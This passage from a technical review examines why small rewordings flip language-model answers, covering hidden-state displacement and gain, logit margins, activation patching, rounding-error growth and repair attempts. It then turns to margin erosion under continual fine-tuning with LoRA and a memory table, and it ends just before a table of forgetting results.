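The templates may also exaggerate the growth. The measurement starts near zero partly because many pairs of prompts end in the same token, so their last positions have the same embedding. Some of the twelve templates end in "Answer:", which an option letter would usually follow, while others stop after the last option. A model should predict different next tokens for these prompts, so its last hidden states should differ.

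Results from models of up to 4 billion parameters may not carry over to larger ones. Liu and Chu found one pattern that changed with size even within that range. In the smaller Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2 models, replacing a word in the second half of the template moved the hidden state further than replacing one in the first half, but in Qwen1.5-4B the reverse was true. The older Pythia and GPT-2 models did not show this change.

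### Whether equal meanings gather together

Showing that a model moves prompts with the same meaning apart requires comparing them with prompts that differ in meaning. Studies that make this comparison on sentences find some convergence. In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026), pairs of paraphrases had dissimilar hidden states in the early layers, where differences in words and grammar dominate, and very similar ones in the central layers. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) compares translations of the same sentence with unrelated sentences. The translations were clearly closer to each other in the middle layers, but only slightly closer in the first and last layers. Both results contradict the view that sentences with the same meaning grow steadily further apart, but they are compatible with a separation in the late layers, when the model shifts from representing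 the content of the text to predicting the exact next word.

Other measurements support the scattering view. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) reports that rewrites with the same meaning sometimes changed the geometry of the hidden states more than edits that changed the meaning. The meaning-changing edits mixed changes in content and surface form, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of meaning.

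Kang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *When Format Changes Meaning*, changed only the format of prompts, varying the capitals in labels such as "Question", the space before the label and the space after the colon to produce eight versions of each prompt. A model counted as inconsistent on a question if its eight answers were not all the same. On common-sense questions, Llama 3.1 8B was inconsistent on 10% and GPT-4o on 7%. On maths problems with step-by-step reasoning, the figures were 75% and 13%. Three people also answered true/false questions in all eight formats, and two of them were almost perfectly consistent. The third was inconsistent on 16% of the questions, but on 24% when the format stayed the same, so format was probably not the reason.

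In Llama 3.1 8B, the last layer's hidden states formed separate groups by prompt format. A simple classifier using four numbers per prompt identified which of the eight formats the prompt had with over 99% accuracy. Formats that were further apart in the hidden states produced different answers more often. The rank correlation between distance and agreement ranged from −0.31 to −0.64 across tasks, where −1 would mean that greater distance always went with less agreement.

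Those figures come from the most predictive layer in each task. Averaged over all layers, the correlations were −0.11 to −0.46. The strongest ones typically came from layers 10 to 18 of the model's 32, whereas the last layers should predict best if the gap kept widening until the output and its final size decided the answer. The averages also seem to compare pairs of formats, of which there are only 28, so they show which formats disagree more, not which questions get a different answer.

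### Tracing wrong answers through the layers

Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, looked for the point at which individual answers go wrong. They used 677 pairs of maths problems from GSM8K. The second version had different names for the people in 341 pairs and a different number format in the other 336, for example "5 dollars" for "$5". Three models each answered every problem with greedy decoding. The table gives the share of pairs that flipped and the results of patching and repair.

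| Model | Flips, names | Flips, numbers | Flips, all pairs | Failures restored by patching | Best repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 27.3% | 63.1% | 45.1% | 3 of 60 | 5.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.5% | 43.8% | 33.5% | 43 of 60 | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.2% | 39.6% | 28.8% | 0 of 60 | 7.2% |

These rates are high for such small edits. They count only answers that went from right to wrong, so the net loss of accuracy may be smaller. The prompt also required the model to put its answer after a fixed marker. If the scorer expected only a number, a reply such as "5 dollars" could count as an error, which might explain part of the gap between numbers and names.

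Han and colleagues used a method called the logit lens to find where the two versions of a problem separate. They applied the output matrix to every layer's hidden state, as *Hallucination-R1* does, and read off the highest-scoring token. The first divergence layer is the earliest layer at which this token differs between the two versions. In Mistral, it came at layer 9.1 on average for flipped answers and at 11.6 for the others. In Llama the averages were 13.0 and 14.7, and in Qwen 17.2 and 19.5. The difference is consistent but of little use for prediction. The measure had a 54% to 61% chance of ranking a flipped case above one that did not flip, where guessing would give 50%. Even when the answer did not flip, the highest-scoring tokens usually differed at some layer.

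Han and colleagues also measured whether the separation grows by computing how different the two predicted distributions were at each layer, and then the share of layers after the first divergence at which this difference increased. A share near 1 means steady amplification. For flipped answers, the average share was 0.62 in Mistral, 0.55 in Llama and only 0.50 in Qwen, compared with 0.55, 0.51 and 0.47 for stable answers. In Mistral, the gap between prompts was 1.7 times as large for flipped answers as for stable ones at layer 4, and 9.9 times as large at the last layer. Part of that increase follows from the definition of a flip, which requires different outputs. The ratio at layer 4 is more informative because the definition doesn't determine it.

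Activation patching tests where in a model a failure arises. The researchers run the reworded prompt, but at one layer they replace the hidden states with those from the original prompt at the positions where the two prompts differ. If this restores the right answer, the information that caused the error passed through those positions at that layer. They repeated this at each layer for 60 flipped answers per model. Patching restored the right answer in 43 cases for Llama, 3 for Mistral and none for Qwen.

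Han and colleagues use this contrast to define three types of failure. They call a model's failures localized if patching restores more than half of them, as in Llama. If patching restores fewer than a tenth, they switch off parts of the network one at a time. They call the failures distributed if switching off attention restores more answers than switching off the feed-forward network, and entangled if the opposite holds. In Mistral, switching off attention restored 27 answers and switching off the feed-forward network restored 21. In Qwen, the counts were 24 and 29. Gaps of five or six cases out of 60 could easily be due to chance. Each type is also based on only one model, so the results can't show that the types apply beyond these three models.

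Patching's failure to restore any answer in Qwen is hard to interpret. Just after the first layer, little of the new wording has spread to other positions, so replacing the states at the changed positions there should nearly recreate the original run and bring back the right answer. But rewriting "$5" as "5 dollars" can change the number of tokens and shift every later one, so a patch that copies a state to the same position number may put it on the wrong word. For this reason, *How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used patching only for edits that keep the number of tokens the same. The contrast between Llama and the other two models may therefore partly reflect how their tokenizers split the edited text. Han and colleagues acknowledge another limit: they analysed the position of the answer, but in a maths problem the mistake may happen earlier, in the working.

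### Internal change behind an unchanged answer

A model can also give the same answer to two prompts while arriving at it differently. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, measured this by dividing an answer's score into contributions from groups of words. They hide some of the words in a question, record the score, and repeat this for every combination. For two words, the contribution of the pair is

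$$I_{12} = v(1,2) - v(1) - v(2) + v(\varnothing),$$

where $v$ is the score with only the listed words visible. The idiom "green hand" means a beginner, which neither word suggests alone, so it should have a large pair contribution. For larger groups the formula adds and subtracts the scores of every subset.

Qin and colleagues compared the largest contributions under templates that differ only in details such as capitals and separators. They call a contribution unstable if it changes sign, more than doubles or falls by more than half. When the answer changed, only 2.7% to 6.8% of the large contributions were stable. When the answer stayed the same, 60% to 80% were still unstable in the cases they examined, which is possible because changes in the parts of a score can cancel out.

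Part of this instability comes from the arithmetic. Computing the contribution of a group of $k$ words requires $2^k$ scores. If each score shifts a little at random, the shift in their sum grows in proportion to $2^{k/2}$, which is 2 for a pair and 16 for a group of eight. As expected, Qin and colleagues found that contributions from large groups were the least stable. The decomposition also holds exactly for any function of the words, so its parts need not match steps in the model's computation.

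Across 50 open models, instability was lower in larger models, in instruction-tuned models, and in prompts with worked examples. It was higher in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts. Qin and colleagues suggest that changing the template may send the same text to different parts. Kang and colleagues also found that larger models were more consistent, but they saw no benefit from worked examples or instruction tuning. Adding four worked examples raised the inconsistency of Llama 3.1 8B on common-sense questions from 10% to 51%. The two studies measure different things, and a model's internal contributions could become steadier while its answers become less consistent. But Qin and colleagues report that lower instability on their measure usually comes with more consistent answers, so the conflict remains.

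Chan and colleagues compared six kinds of edit to Wikipedia text in four sizes of GPT-2 and two small Qwen2.5 models. In GPT-2, they measured the similarity between hidden states for the original and edited text using centered kernel alignment, which ignores the hidden states' overall scale. Letter noise and typos lowered the similarity most, while shuffling tokens left it relatively high. But typos change how the text splits into tokens, so the comparison often pairs hidden states from different words.

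In their experiments, a larger internal change did not always come with a larger change in output. When they replaced 30% of the tokens at random, the hidden states of the GPT-2 models changed more than those of the Qwen models on one measure of their geometry, but the GPT-2 models' predictions of the text worsened less. Replacements that an algorithm picked to do the most damage hurt GPT-2's predictions much more than random tokens in the same positions. Random replacements also change the meaning of the text, so of the six kinds of edit, only typos and synonyms come close to rewording.

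### Rounding errors

Some changes grow from layer to layer because computers round numbers after each step, to about seven digits in the common 32-bit format. In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) added tiny amounts to the input embeddings of Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b and tracked the change through the layers. In the early layers, the change either was rounded away, leaving the output identical, or grew by a factor of up to about a million.

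The effect of a change depends on its size. The smallest changes vanish. Somewhat larger ones, around $10^{-10}$, grow at similar rates in every direction because rounding errors dominate. The growth of changes around 0.1 depends on how sensitive the model itself is to each direction. The overall pattern was the same in 16-bit and 64-bit calculations, but the thresholds were different.

A difference of $10^{-10}$ that grows a million-fold is still only 0.0001. In three of the four combinations of model and dataset, the gap between the two highest logits stayed the same to four decimal places. Rounding can decide the answer when that gap is almost zero. Islam and colleagues constructed such near-ties and found that about 16% of neighbouring points on a very fine grid gave different answers.

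A wording change replaces at least one whole embedding, which is a far larger change than a rounding error, so rounding is unlikely to explain most flips after a synonym or a typo. Rounding better explains differences between identical runs, since hardware can add numbers in a different order each time. In a long answer, a near-tie at one token can change all the text after it. Islam and colleagues also averaged many runs with added noise, which lowered an inflated estimate of the model's sensitivity from above 900 to about 600, close to the theoretical 615. This corrects the measurement, but they did not test whether averaging makes answers more stable.

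### Attempts to repair a model

Han and colleagues tried three ways to repair flips inside the model, which might work if flips came from a few identifiable places. One adds a fixed correction to the hidden state, equal to the average difference between original and reworded prompts. Another fine-tunes only the layers that their tests had picked out, which in Llama were three layers with 8.2% of the parameters. Both recovered between 5% and 12% of the flipped answers, and did best in Llama. The third, the knowledge-editing technique ROME, made Qwen slightly worse, and most of the edited cases produced malformed output.

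Patching had corrected 72% of the tested failures in Llama, far more than any repair. But patching copies hidden states from the prompt that the model answered correctly, and a repair has to work without them. The fixed correction's weak result suggests that different questions need different corrections. If the same shift caused most of the errors, subtracting its average should have corrected more of them.

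Kang and colleagues tried to make answers consistent without looking for a faulty part of the model. They had the model answer each prompt ten times and kept the most common answer. On maths problems, Llama 3.1 8B's inconsistency fell from 75% to 52%, and its accuracy rose from 54% to 74%. On common-sense questions without step-by-step reasoning, its inconsistency rose from 10% to 14%.

Kang and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on all eight formats of a small set of questions. This often helped on new questions in the same formats. With worked examples in the prompt, inconsistency fell from 51% to 13% on common-sense questions, but it rose from 24% to 34% on true/false questions. They then tested 32 formats that were not in the training data, including bulleted lists and indented text, on questions the model had already seen. Accuracy rose from 76% to 92%, as expected for familiar questions,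 but inconsistency went from 18% to 21%, so the model was no less sensitive to unfamiliar formats.

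## The view that margin and direction decide, not the size of the shift

On a rival account, a rewording flips an answer when the original margin is small and the rewording shifts the hidden state towards a wrong answer. The size of the shift matters less, because a large shift in a harmless direction does not change the answer. Hu and colleagues make the main case for this account, with experiments on two open models, Qwen3-32B and Gemma 4 31B.

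The questions are multiple-choice, and each answer is one letter from A to D. The clean margin is the logit margin on the original prompt, computed from only the logits of those four letters.

### Displacement and gain across a window of layers

The other two measurements compare the original and the reworded prompt at the last token, at the start and the end of a short stretch of layers called a window. Write $\delta_{in}$ for the displacement at the start of the window and $\delta_{out}$ for the displacement at the end. The incoming displacement is the length of $\delta_{in}$, and the gain is

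$$G = \frac{\lVert \delta_{out} \rVert}{\lVert \delta_{in} \rVert}.$$

A gain above 1 means the hidden states of the two prompts moved further apart inside the window, and a gain below 1 means they moved closer together.

Gain ignores direction. To recover it, Hu and colleagues split the later displacement into a part along the incoming one and a part $r$ at right angles to it:

$$\delta_{out} = (1+q)\,\delta_{in} + r, \qquad r \cdot \delta_{in} = 0.$$

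The number $q$ measures how much the window stretches or shrinks the incoming displacement, and $r$ is what the window adds at right angles to it. By Pythagoras, $G^2 = (1+q)^2 + \rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the length of $r$ divided by the length of $\delta_{in}$. The gain $G$ depends on the length of $r$ but not its direction, so two rewrites can have the same gain and opposite effects on the answer.

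In the example with "Charles" and "Alfred", the hidden state is (3, 1), the margin is 2 and the difference between the output vectors is (1, −1). Suppose two rewrites enter the window with the displacement (1, 1), which doesn't affect the margin. The window halves this to (0.5, 0.5), so $q$ is −0.5. It also adds (−1.1, 1.1) for the first rewrite and (1.1, −1.1) for the second. The final displacements are (−0.6, 1.6) and (1.6, −0.6), both with a length of 1.7 and a gain of 1.2. If the output matrix acts directly on the state after the window, the first displacement lowers the margin to −0.2, so "Alfred" gets the higher score, while the second raises the margin to 4.2.

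### Do the rewrites keep the meaning?

The first experiment uses 500 questions from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, and six kinds of rewrite from *RUPBench* (Wang and Zhao, 2024). Wang and Zhao produced the rewrites mostly with automatic rules and had ten people with at least an undergraduate degree review them. A rewrite passed if six of the ten approved it, and the reviewers reworded the unreadable ones.

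Hu and colleagues later ran a stricter, AI-assisted audit of 600 rewrites of 100 of the questions. The audit did not use the models' answers or any internal measurements. The table shows its verdicts and the share of initially correct answers that each kind of rewrite flipped in the full experiment.

| Rewrite | What it does | Flips, Qwen | Flips, Gemma | Passed audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist | Inserts web addresses or social media handles | 7.0% | 7.2% | 100 of 100 |
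| Stress | Inserts phrases such as "and true is true" | 7.3% | 5.8% | 100 of 100 |
| Red herring | Adds plausible but irrelevant information | 7.8% | 5.4% | 61 of 100 |
| Compound | Adds words such as "although" and "several" | 5.0% | 4.9% | 0 of 100 |
| It-cleft | "It was the dog that chased the cat" | 9.5% | 9.8% | 0 of 100 |
| Wh-cleft | "What the dog chased was the cat" | 11.8% | 10.1% | 0 of 100 |

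Adding "several" to a question can easily change its meaning, but rewriting it as a cleft sentence normally does not. That the audit rejected every cleft therefore suggests that either the automatic rewriting was faulty or the rule was too strict. The audit's records show that some rewrites received default verdicts with listed exceptions, so Hu and colleagues treat the labels as preliminary.

If changes of meaning caused most of the flips, the rejected rewrites should have flipped answers more often than those that passed. Among the audited rewrites of questions that Qwen had answered correctly, 7.4% of the rejected ones (21 rewrites) flipped the answer, compared with 8.6% of those that passed (19 rewrites). These counts are small, but they give no sign that the results depend on faulty rewrites.

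For a second set, Hu and colleagues used new rewrites of 250 questions from ReClor, a benchmark of logic problems from admission tests such as the LSAT. The rewrites substitute words, restructure the grammar or add irrelevant context. An AI screening approved 707 of 746 candidates, rejected 18 for changing the meaning and 10 for problems with grammar or the rules, and marked 11 as uncertain. Of the approved rewrites, 2.5% flipped a correct answer from Qwen, compared with 8.1% on MMLU. Better screening may explain part of that gap, but the questions also differ.

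### Predicting which answers flip

Qwen answered 399 of the 500 original MMLU questions correctly, and 193 of the 2,394 rewrites of those questions flipped its answer. Gemma answered 428 correctly, and 185 of the 2,568 rewrites flipped its answer. Hu and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to estimate the probability of failure from a weighted sum of the clean margin, the incoming displacement and the gain. They trained it on five kinds of rewrite and tested it on the sixth, using questions that were not in the training data.

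They scored the predictions by AUROC, the chance of ranking a flipped case above an unflipped one, where guessing gives 0.5. For Qwen, the clean margin alone reached 0.869 and all three measurements together reached 0.953. For Gemma, the figures were 0.787 and 0.910. Qwen's score was between 0.945 and 0.959 for every kind of rewrite, and adding the kind of rewrite as an extra input didn't improve it. Flips from inserted web addresses and flips from rearranged grammar therefore look alike on these three measurements.

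Halfway through Qwen's 64 layers, the length of the displacement alone predicted flips no better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.462. It was more informative in later layers. For 92 questions, some rewrites flipped Qwen's answer and others did not. The clean margin can't distinguish between rewrites of the same question, because it is the same for all of them. In 68% of the 625 possible pairs, the rewrite that flipped the answer had the larger displacement at layer 52, and in 78% it had the larger gain between layers 52 and 54. Size therefore helps predict flips in the late layers, but it doesn't determine them alone.

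Hu and colleagues had first tried to account for direction with the linear estimate from the previous section, which did worse than the clean margin alone (an AUROC of 0.683). They multiplied the displacement halfway through the model by the gradient of the margin and predicted a flip when the estimated loss of margin exceeded the margin itself. This never happened for five kinds of rewrite, and it happened in only 0.25% of cases for it-clefts, which actually flipped 9.5% of answers.

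A similar estimate worked when it was made much closer to the output. On the ReClor rewrites, the three measurements had an AUROC of 0.974, and adding the estimated effect of the displacement at layer 54 on the margin raised it to 1.000. That test had only 14 flips, and fewer layers remain after layer 54 to distort the estimate. Computing the estimate also requires the correct answer and a run on the original prompt, so it can be used to explain a flip but not to warn a user who has only the reworded question.

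The predictor also transferred less well than the MMLU scores suggest. Hu and colleagues fitted it on MMLU and applied it to the ReClor rewrites without refitting. For Qwen it scored 0.926, below the 0.956 that the clean margin reached alone, and it predicted an average flip rate of 10% when the true rate was 2.5%. Replacing the gain with the length of the displacement at the end of the window raised the score to 0.978, but they devised that version after seeing the first result. They settled on both versions before running Gemma on ReClor, where the original scored 0.934 and the revised version 0.969.

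The choice of window is another reason to discount the 0.953. Hu and colleagues tried several windows and kept the one that best predicted MMLU failures, layers 52 to 54 in Qwen and 38 to 45 in Gemma. They held out questions when fitting the weights but not when choosing the window. The advantage over the clean margin doesn't depend entirely on that choice, since the windows ending at layers 52 and 56 in Qwen gave 0.923 and 0.916.

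Hu and colleagues used the predictor to search for new failures. An automatic generator rewrote 241 MMLU questions outside the fitting data. Over three rounds, the search kept the rewrites with the highest predicted risk and varied them, without checking the model's answers. Of the selected rewrites, 20.0% flipped the answer, compared with 2.5% of rewrites with a low predicted risk. They also sorted the selected rewrites by how they changed the wording, hoping to find a seventh kind of harmful edit. They found 12 clusters but no reusable rule.

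*Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026) studies a more artificial kind of change by placing trained vectors, instead of words, in front of logic problems to push a model towards a chosen answer. In all three models tested, knowing the clean margin and the type of answer improved predictions of how the answer scores would change.

### Changing the direction while keeping the size

Gain doesn't include direction, so the predictions can't show that direction matters. Hu and colleagues tested this by editing hidden states. For each of 44 MMLU questions, they took one rewrite that Qwen answered wrongly and one that it answered correctly. They edited the failing rewrite's state after layer 54, keeping the incoming displacement, the gain and the lengths of both parts, and changing only the direction of the perpendicular part to match the successful rewrite.

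This edit repaired 33 of the 44 answers (75%). Turning the same part by an equal angle in random directions repaired about 39%, probably because many other directions are less harmful than the original one. The reverse edit gave successful rewrites the direction of a failing one and broke 34% of the answers, compared with about 1% for random directions. Only seven ReClor questions met the conditions for the test, and the edit repaired five answers and broke two.

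One objection is that the new direction may simply carry the right letter, because it was taken ten layers before the output in a run where the model chose that letter. A narrower set of experiments, on the output of one layer's attention part at the last token, helps to separate the two explanations. In the run on the reworded prompt, Hu and colleagues added the difference between that part's output on the original prompt and its output on the reworded one, then let the remaining layers run.

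The first version of this test failed. Hu and colleagues chose which part to correct by its average effect over all rewrites, and on 244 new rewrites the average benefit was indistinguishable from zero for each of the three kinds. The correction fixed none of the three flipped answers in that sample. It still shortened the displacement at the end of the window by about 10%, so bringing the hidden states closer together was not enough to improve the answers. One reason is that many rewrites had increased the margin, and undoing them lowered it.

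They then chose the part of the model based only on its effect on failures, which gave the attention output of layer 54, and fixed that rule before testing 250 more ReClor questions. Of 621 rewrites, 27 flipped the answer, and the correction repaired 13 of these. They also tried four random corrections of the same length on each flip, and none of the 108 attempts succeeded.

Over all 621 rewrites, the average benefit was again indistinguishable from zero. The correction helps only where an answer has already flipped, and computing it requires the original prompt, so it is useful for diagnosis but not as a general repair. Each kind of rewrite also had only 6 to 11 flips, fewer than the 20 that Hu and colleagues had set as the minimum for interpreting a single kind.

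In Gemma, corrections computed for other questions were not especially good at bringing a displaced hidden state back, contrary to what Hu and colleagues expected. They compared each correction with an artificial mirror image that moves the state equally close to the original, and the mirror image reduced the later displacement more in 38 of 48 cases. Neither kind repaired many answers. The real corrections succeeded in 10 of 192 attempts and the mirror images in 8 of 192.

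All of these edits change only the last token's state, but the rest of the reworded prompt also affects the answer. On 601 ReClor rewrites, the rewording changed the margin by 1.15 on average. Copying the last token's state at layer 54 from the reworded prompt into the run on the original prompt produced a margin change that differed from the actual one by 0.39 on average.

### Flips that depend on the order of the options

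To test whether the corrections merely carried the letter of the right option, Hu and colleagues presented the ReClor questions with the four options in four different orders. They kept 189 questions that Qwen, given the original wording, answered correctly in every order, along with 538 rewrites of them. Of these rewrites, 32 flipped the answer in at least one order: 28 in one order, three in two, one in three and none in all four.

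A rewrite that made the model misunderstand the question should cause errors in every order of the options. Errors in only one order suggest that most of these flips happened where the margin between option letters was small, and a particular combination of wording and layout was enough to make the model choose the wrong one. The selection of questions makes this pattern more likely, because it leaves out those the model got wrong in some order even before the rewording. The experiments are also limited as evidence about other tasks. Open-ended answers have no option letters to confuse, but they have many tokens at which the margin can be small.

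The 32 rewrites produced 37 flips. For each flip, Hu and colleagues compared the correction from the question's own original wording with corrections of equal length from other sources:

| Source of the correction | Flips repaired | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The same question and option order, original wording | 16 of 37 | 43% |
| Other questions with the same correct letter | 10 of 148 | 7% |
| Other questions with a different correct letter | 4 of 148 | 3% |
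| Random directions | 0 of 148 | 0% |

Sharing the correct letter therefore explains only a small part of the repair, and the rest depends on the particular question and layout. When Hu and colleagues reordered the options but inserted the attention output from the old order, Qwen chose the old letter in 400 of 1,614 cases, up from 8 without the edit. That edit was typically about five times as large as the matched correction, so its size may have contributed to the increase.

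Even for one question, the harmful direction can depend on which wrong answer is gaining on the correct one. In a small example from *Hallucination-R1*, a model answered "film" to one paraphrase of a question and "English" to another, when the correct answer was "Greek". The findings above don't support a single direction of failure that one could find once and remove everywhere, and Hu and colleagues don't claim that one exists.

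### Directions that matter more in other models

Experiments that disturb hidden states without changing any words also find that direction matters. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) describes regions in which small changes to a hidden state barely affect the output, separated by boundaries where a small change has a large effect. The boundaries became sharper with training and with model size.

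Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, measured how far one can rotate a hidden state before it leaves such a region. In six models, they rotated the state at an early layer, keeping its length fixed, and measured the change near the end of the network. On one measure, the most sensitive direction produced about 70 times the response of the least sensitive. They also built directions from pairs of sentences that differ in one concept, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". The models tolerated larger rotations towards a mixture of two such directions than a rule based only on size would predict. These results show that direction can matter greatly. However, the prompts were only five tokens long and an artificial rotation is not a rewording, so the results don't show how often a typo moves the state in a sensitive direction.

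Lengthening a hidden state shifts it along its own direction, while rotating it shifts it across that direction. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) compared the two kinds of shift at equal size in the small model Pythia-410M. Rotation raised the model's prediction error 43 times as much as a change of length for the smallest shifts, but less than twice as much for large ones. On a test of grammar, however, changes of length did more damage. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) and *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) also found that direction mattered more than length. Direction matters more partly because the models' normalisation steps rescale each vector, which removes much of any change in its length.

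### How large a change a prediction survives

If a dangerous direction is hard to know in advance, one can ask instead how large a change in any direction a prediction can survive. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, propose the Token Constraint Bound for this purpose. It needs only one prompt and no correct answer. They take the hidden state just before the output matrix and use its gradients to estimate how far it can move before the probabilities of all tokens, treated as one long vector, shift by more than a chosen amount $\epsilon$. The formula is

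$$\delta_{TCB} = \frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{\sum_i o_i^2 \,\lVert w_i - \mu \rVert^2}},$$

where $o_i$ is the probability of token $i$, $w_i$ is its output vector and $\mu$ is the average of all output vectors, weighted by probability. The bound is large when the likely tokens have output vectors close to that average.

Confidence, the probability of the top token, doesn't account for the positions of the output vectors. Liu and colleagues tested the effect of these positions by moving the vectors of the ten strongest rivals towards or away from the top token's vector while holding all probabilities fixed. The bound rose and fell as expected for 90% of the prompts. If two tokens have similar output vectors, a shift in the hidden state changes both logits by similar amounts, so reversing their order takes a larger shift.

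But the bound can overestimate the distance to a flip. In the two-token example, "Charles" has a probability of 0.88 and "Alfred" has 0.12. Moving to a tie at 0.5 each changes the probability vector by 0.54, and setting $\epsilon$ to 0.54 gives a bound of 2.6. The shortest shift that produces a tie has length 1.4. The bound is too large because it uses the rate of change at the starting point, and the probabilities change faster as the margin shrinks.

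The bound can also be large when a model is very unsure. If a thousand tokens each have a probability of about 0.1%, a tiny shift can change which one is most likely while barely changing the probability vector, so the bound is large. The experiments, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, show the same effect. Across 309 varied prompts, the bound correlated at 0.95 with how widely the probability was spread over tokens and at −0.40 with the gap between the two highest logits. Across 360 prompts where the model was confident, the bound's correlation with that gap was 0.62.

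A model can also be confident and stable but wrong. One GSM8K problem asks how many branches Felix trims per tree, given his pay per branch, the number of trees and his total earnings. Llama 3.1 8B solved it with worked examples in the prompt. Adding the irrelevant sentence that Felix works seven days a week made every answer wrong, yet the bound rose from 8.2 to 47.0. Liu and colleagues call such a state stably wrong. In this case, though, confidence alone gives nearly the same result, because the gap between the top two logits also rose, from 3.25 to 5.23. Across the eight versions of the prompt they tried, the bound and the concentration of the probabilities gave almost the same ranking.

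The bound did better as a guide for revising prompts. Prompts chosen to give the correct answer a high probability averaged 70% accuracy, and 40% in the worst case after small changes to the prompt. Prompts chosen for both accuracy and a high bound averaged 72%, and 65% in the worst case. This suggests that considering stability as well as confidence helps when choosing between prompts, but it doesn't show whether the bound can identify which individual answers a rewording will flip, as the predictor from Hu and colleagues does.

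For that purpose, the exact distance to the nearest rival's boundary is simpler. It follows from the margin identity and needs no linear estimate. It is still a worst case, because it is the distance for a shift that points straight at the nearest rival, and most shifts of the same length point elsewhere.

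## The view that each update reduces the margin of older knowledge

The distance from a hidden state to the nearest rival's boundary also limits how far an update can shift that state before the model gets the answer wrong. On this view, each update reduces that distance for questions the model already answers correctly, even though the prompts stay the same. Wu makes the main argument for this view, using formulas for how drift builds up over many updates and an experiment in which one model learned seven tasks in a row.

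### How a margin runs out

Write $h_0$ for the hidden state of a prompt just after the model has learned the answer, and $v_j$ for the drift that update $j$ causes on that prompt. The separate drifts add up, so with a fixed output matrix the margin over a rival $c$ changes after $t$ updates by

$$m_t - m_0 = (u_y - u_c)\cdot(v_1 + v_2 + \dots + v_t).$$

In the example with only "Charles" and "Alfred", the hidden state is (3, 1), the margin is 2 and the nearest tie is 1.4 away. Suppose a developer then makes three updates on unrelated topics:

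| Update | Drift | Length of drift | Change in margin | Margin afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−0.4, 0.5) | 0.6 | −0.9 | 1.1 |
| 2 | (0.9, 0.6) | 1.1 | +0.3 | 1.4 |
| 3 | (−0.7, 0.9) | 1.1 | −1.6 | −0.2 |

Each drift is shorter than 1.4, so none of them alone could have flipped the answer from the starting point. Update 2 restored some of the margin. After update 3, "Alfred" scores 8.8 and "Charles" 8.6, so the answer flips. A developer who checked only the answers would have noticed nothing before that.

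The length of the total drift depends on how the separate drifts line up:

$$\lVert v_1 + \dots + v_t \rVert^2 = \sum_j \lVert v_j \rVert^2 + 2\sum_{a<b} v_a \cdot v_b.$$

If seven drifts of length 1 all point the same way, their total has length 7. If they are at right angles to each other, it has length 2.6. If each one reverses the one before, it is never longer than 1. Wu divides the squared length of the total by the sum of the squared lengths of the individual drifts. A ratio above 1 means the updates reinforced one another on balance, and a ratio below 1 means they partly cancelled. In the three-update example the ratio is 1.4.

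### Three places to write new knowledge

Wu trained Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a 48-layer mixture-of-experts model, to produce inflected forms of words in seven languages, starting with Northern Sami and Navajo and ending with Amharic. Each language was one task with 5,000 training examples. Besides its ordinary weights, the model has a memory table of 320 million rows. Each run of two or three consecutive tokens points to a few rows, and the model adds their contents to the hidden state at the second layer.

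One scheme trained only the table rows that the new examples use. The other two used LoRA, one with a shared adapter and one with a new adapter merged after each task.

Wu measured two kinds of drift. Drift on general inputs compares the updated model with the original one, on 128 maths problems and 64 coding problems that are not part of any task. Drift on learned inputs uses test questions from a task the model has already learned, and compares the updated model with the version saved just after that task. Both are relative to the length of the old hidden states:

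$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_x \lVert h_{\text{after}}(x) - h_{\text{before}}(x) \rVert^2}{\sum_x \lVert h_{\text{before}}(x) \rVert^2}}.$$

The table gives the drift on general inputs, measured at the last token of the prompt. A drift of 100% is as long as the original vectors.

| Where the updates go | Maths, after task 1 | After task 3 | After task 5 | After task 7 | Code, after task 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
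| Memory table | 25% | 25% | 26% | 26% | 15% |
| Merged LoRA | 45% | 52% | 76% | 64% | 35% |
| Shared LoRA | 46% | 75% | 67% | 97% | 39% |

On code, the drift of both LoRA schemes grew with every task. On maths it grew unevenly, and merged LoRA's drift fell back from 76% to 64%. The memory table's drift stayed flat after the first task.

The table's seven drifts on maths would have added up to 69% if they had been at right angles to each other, so its updates were not small. Wu's ratio was 0.15 for the table, compared with 0.40 for merged LoRA and 0.56 for shared LoRA, so each table update largely undid the effect of earlier ones on these inputs.

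In every scheme, more than 96% of the squared drift came from changes in the hidden states' direction, and the rest from changes in their length. On maths, the average cosine between old and new states was 0.45 for shared LoRA, an angle of about 63 degrees, and 0.97 for the memory table, about 15 degrees. The figures depend on position in the text. Within the worked solutions to the maths problems, the drift for shared LoRA was 50% to 63%, but the three schemes ranked in the same order.

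Large drift on general inputs did not always do damage. The original model solved 71 of the 128 maths problems. After seven tasks, it solved 68 with the memory table, 32 with shared LoRA and 94 with merged LoRA, even though merged LoRA had moved the hidden states by 64%. Much of the difference comes from answer format. The scorer couldn't read 56 of the original model's answers, compared with 59 for the memory table, 96 for shared LoRA and 33 for merged LoRA.

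The most direct evidence on margins comes from the first token of each reference solution. On maths problems, the median margin of this token hardly changed with the memory table, but fell by 3.1 with merged LoRA and by 4.4 with shared LoRA. The original model ranked the token first in only 10 of the 128 problems. After seven tasks, it no longer ranked first in 4 of those 10 with the table, 9 with shared LoRA and all 10 with merged LoRA. But a correct solution can begin in many ways, and merged LoRA solved more problems than before. On code, the token still ranked first in all 60 cases where it had done so originally.

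### Forgetting follows drift on learned inputs

The memory table looks much worse on the tasks the model had just learned. The next table averages over the six tasks that were followed by others, except for the last column, which covers all seven. The error is the average negative log-probability of the tokens in the correct answer.

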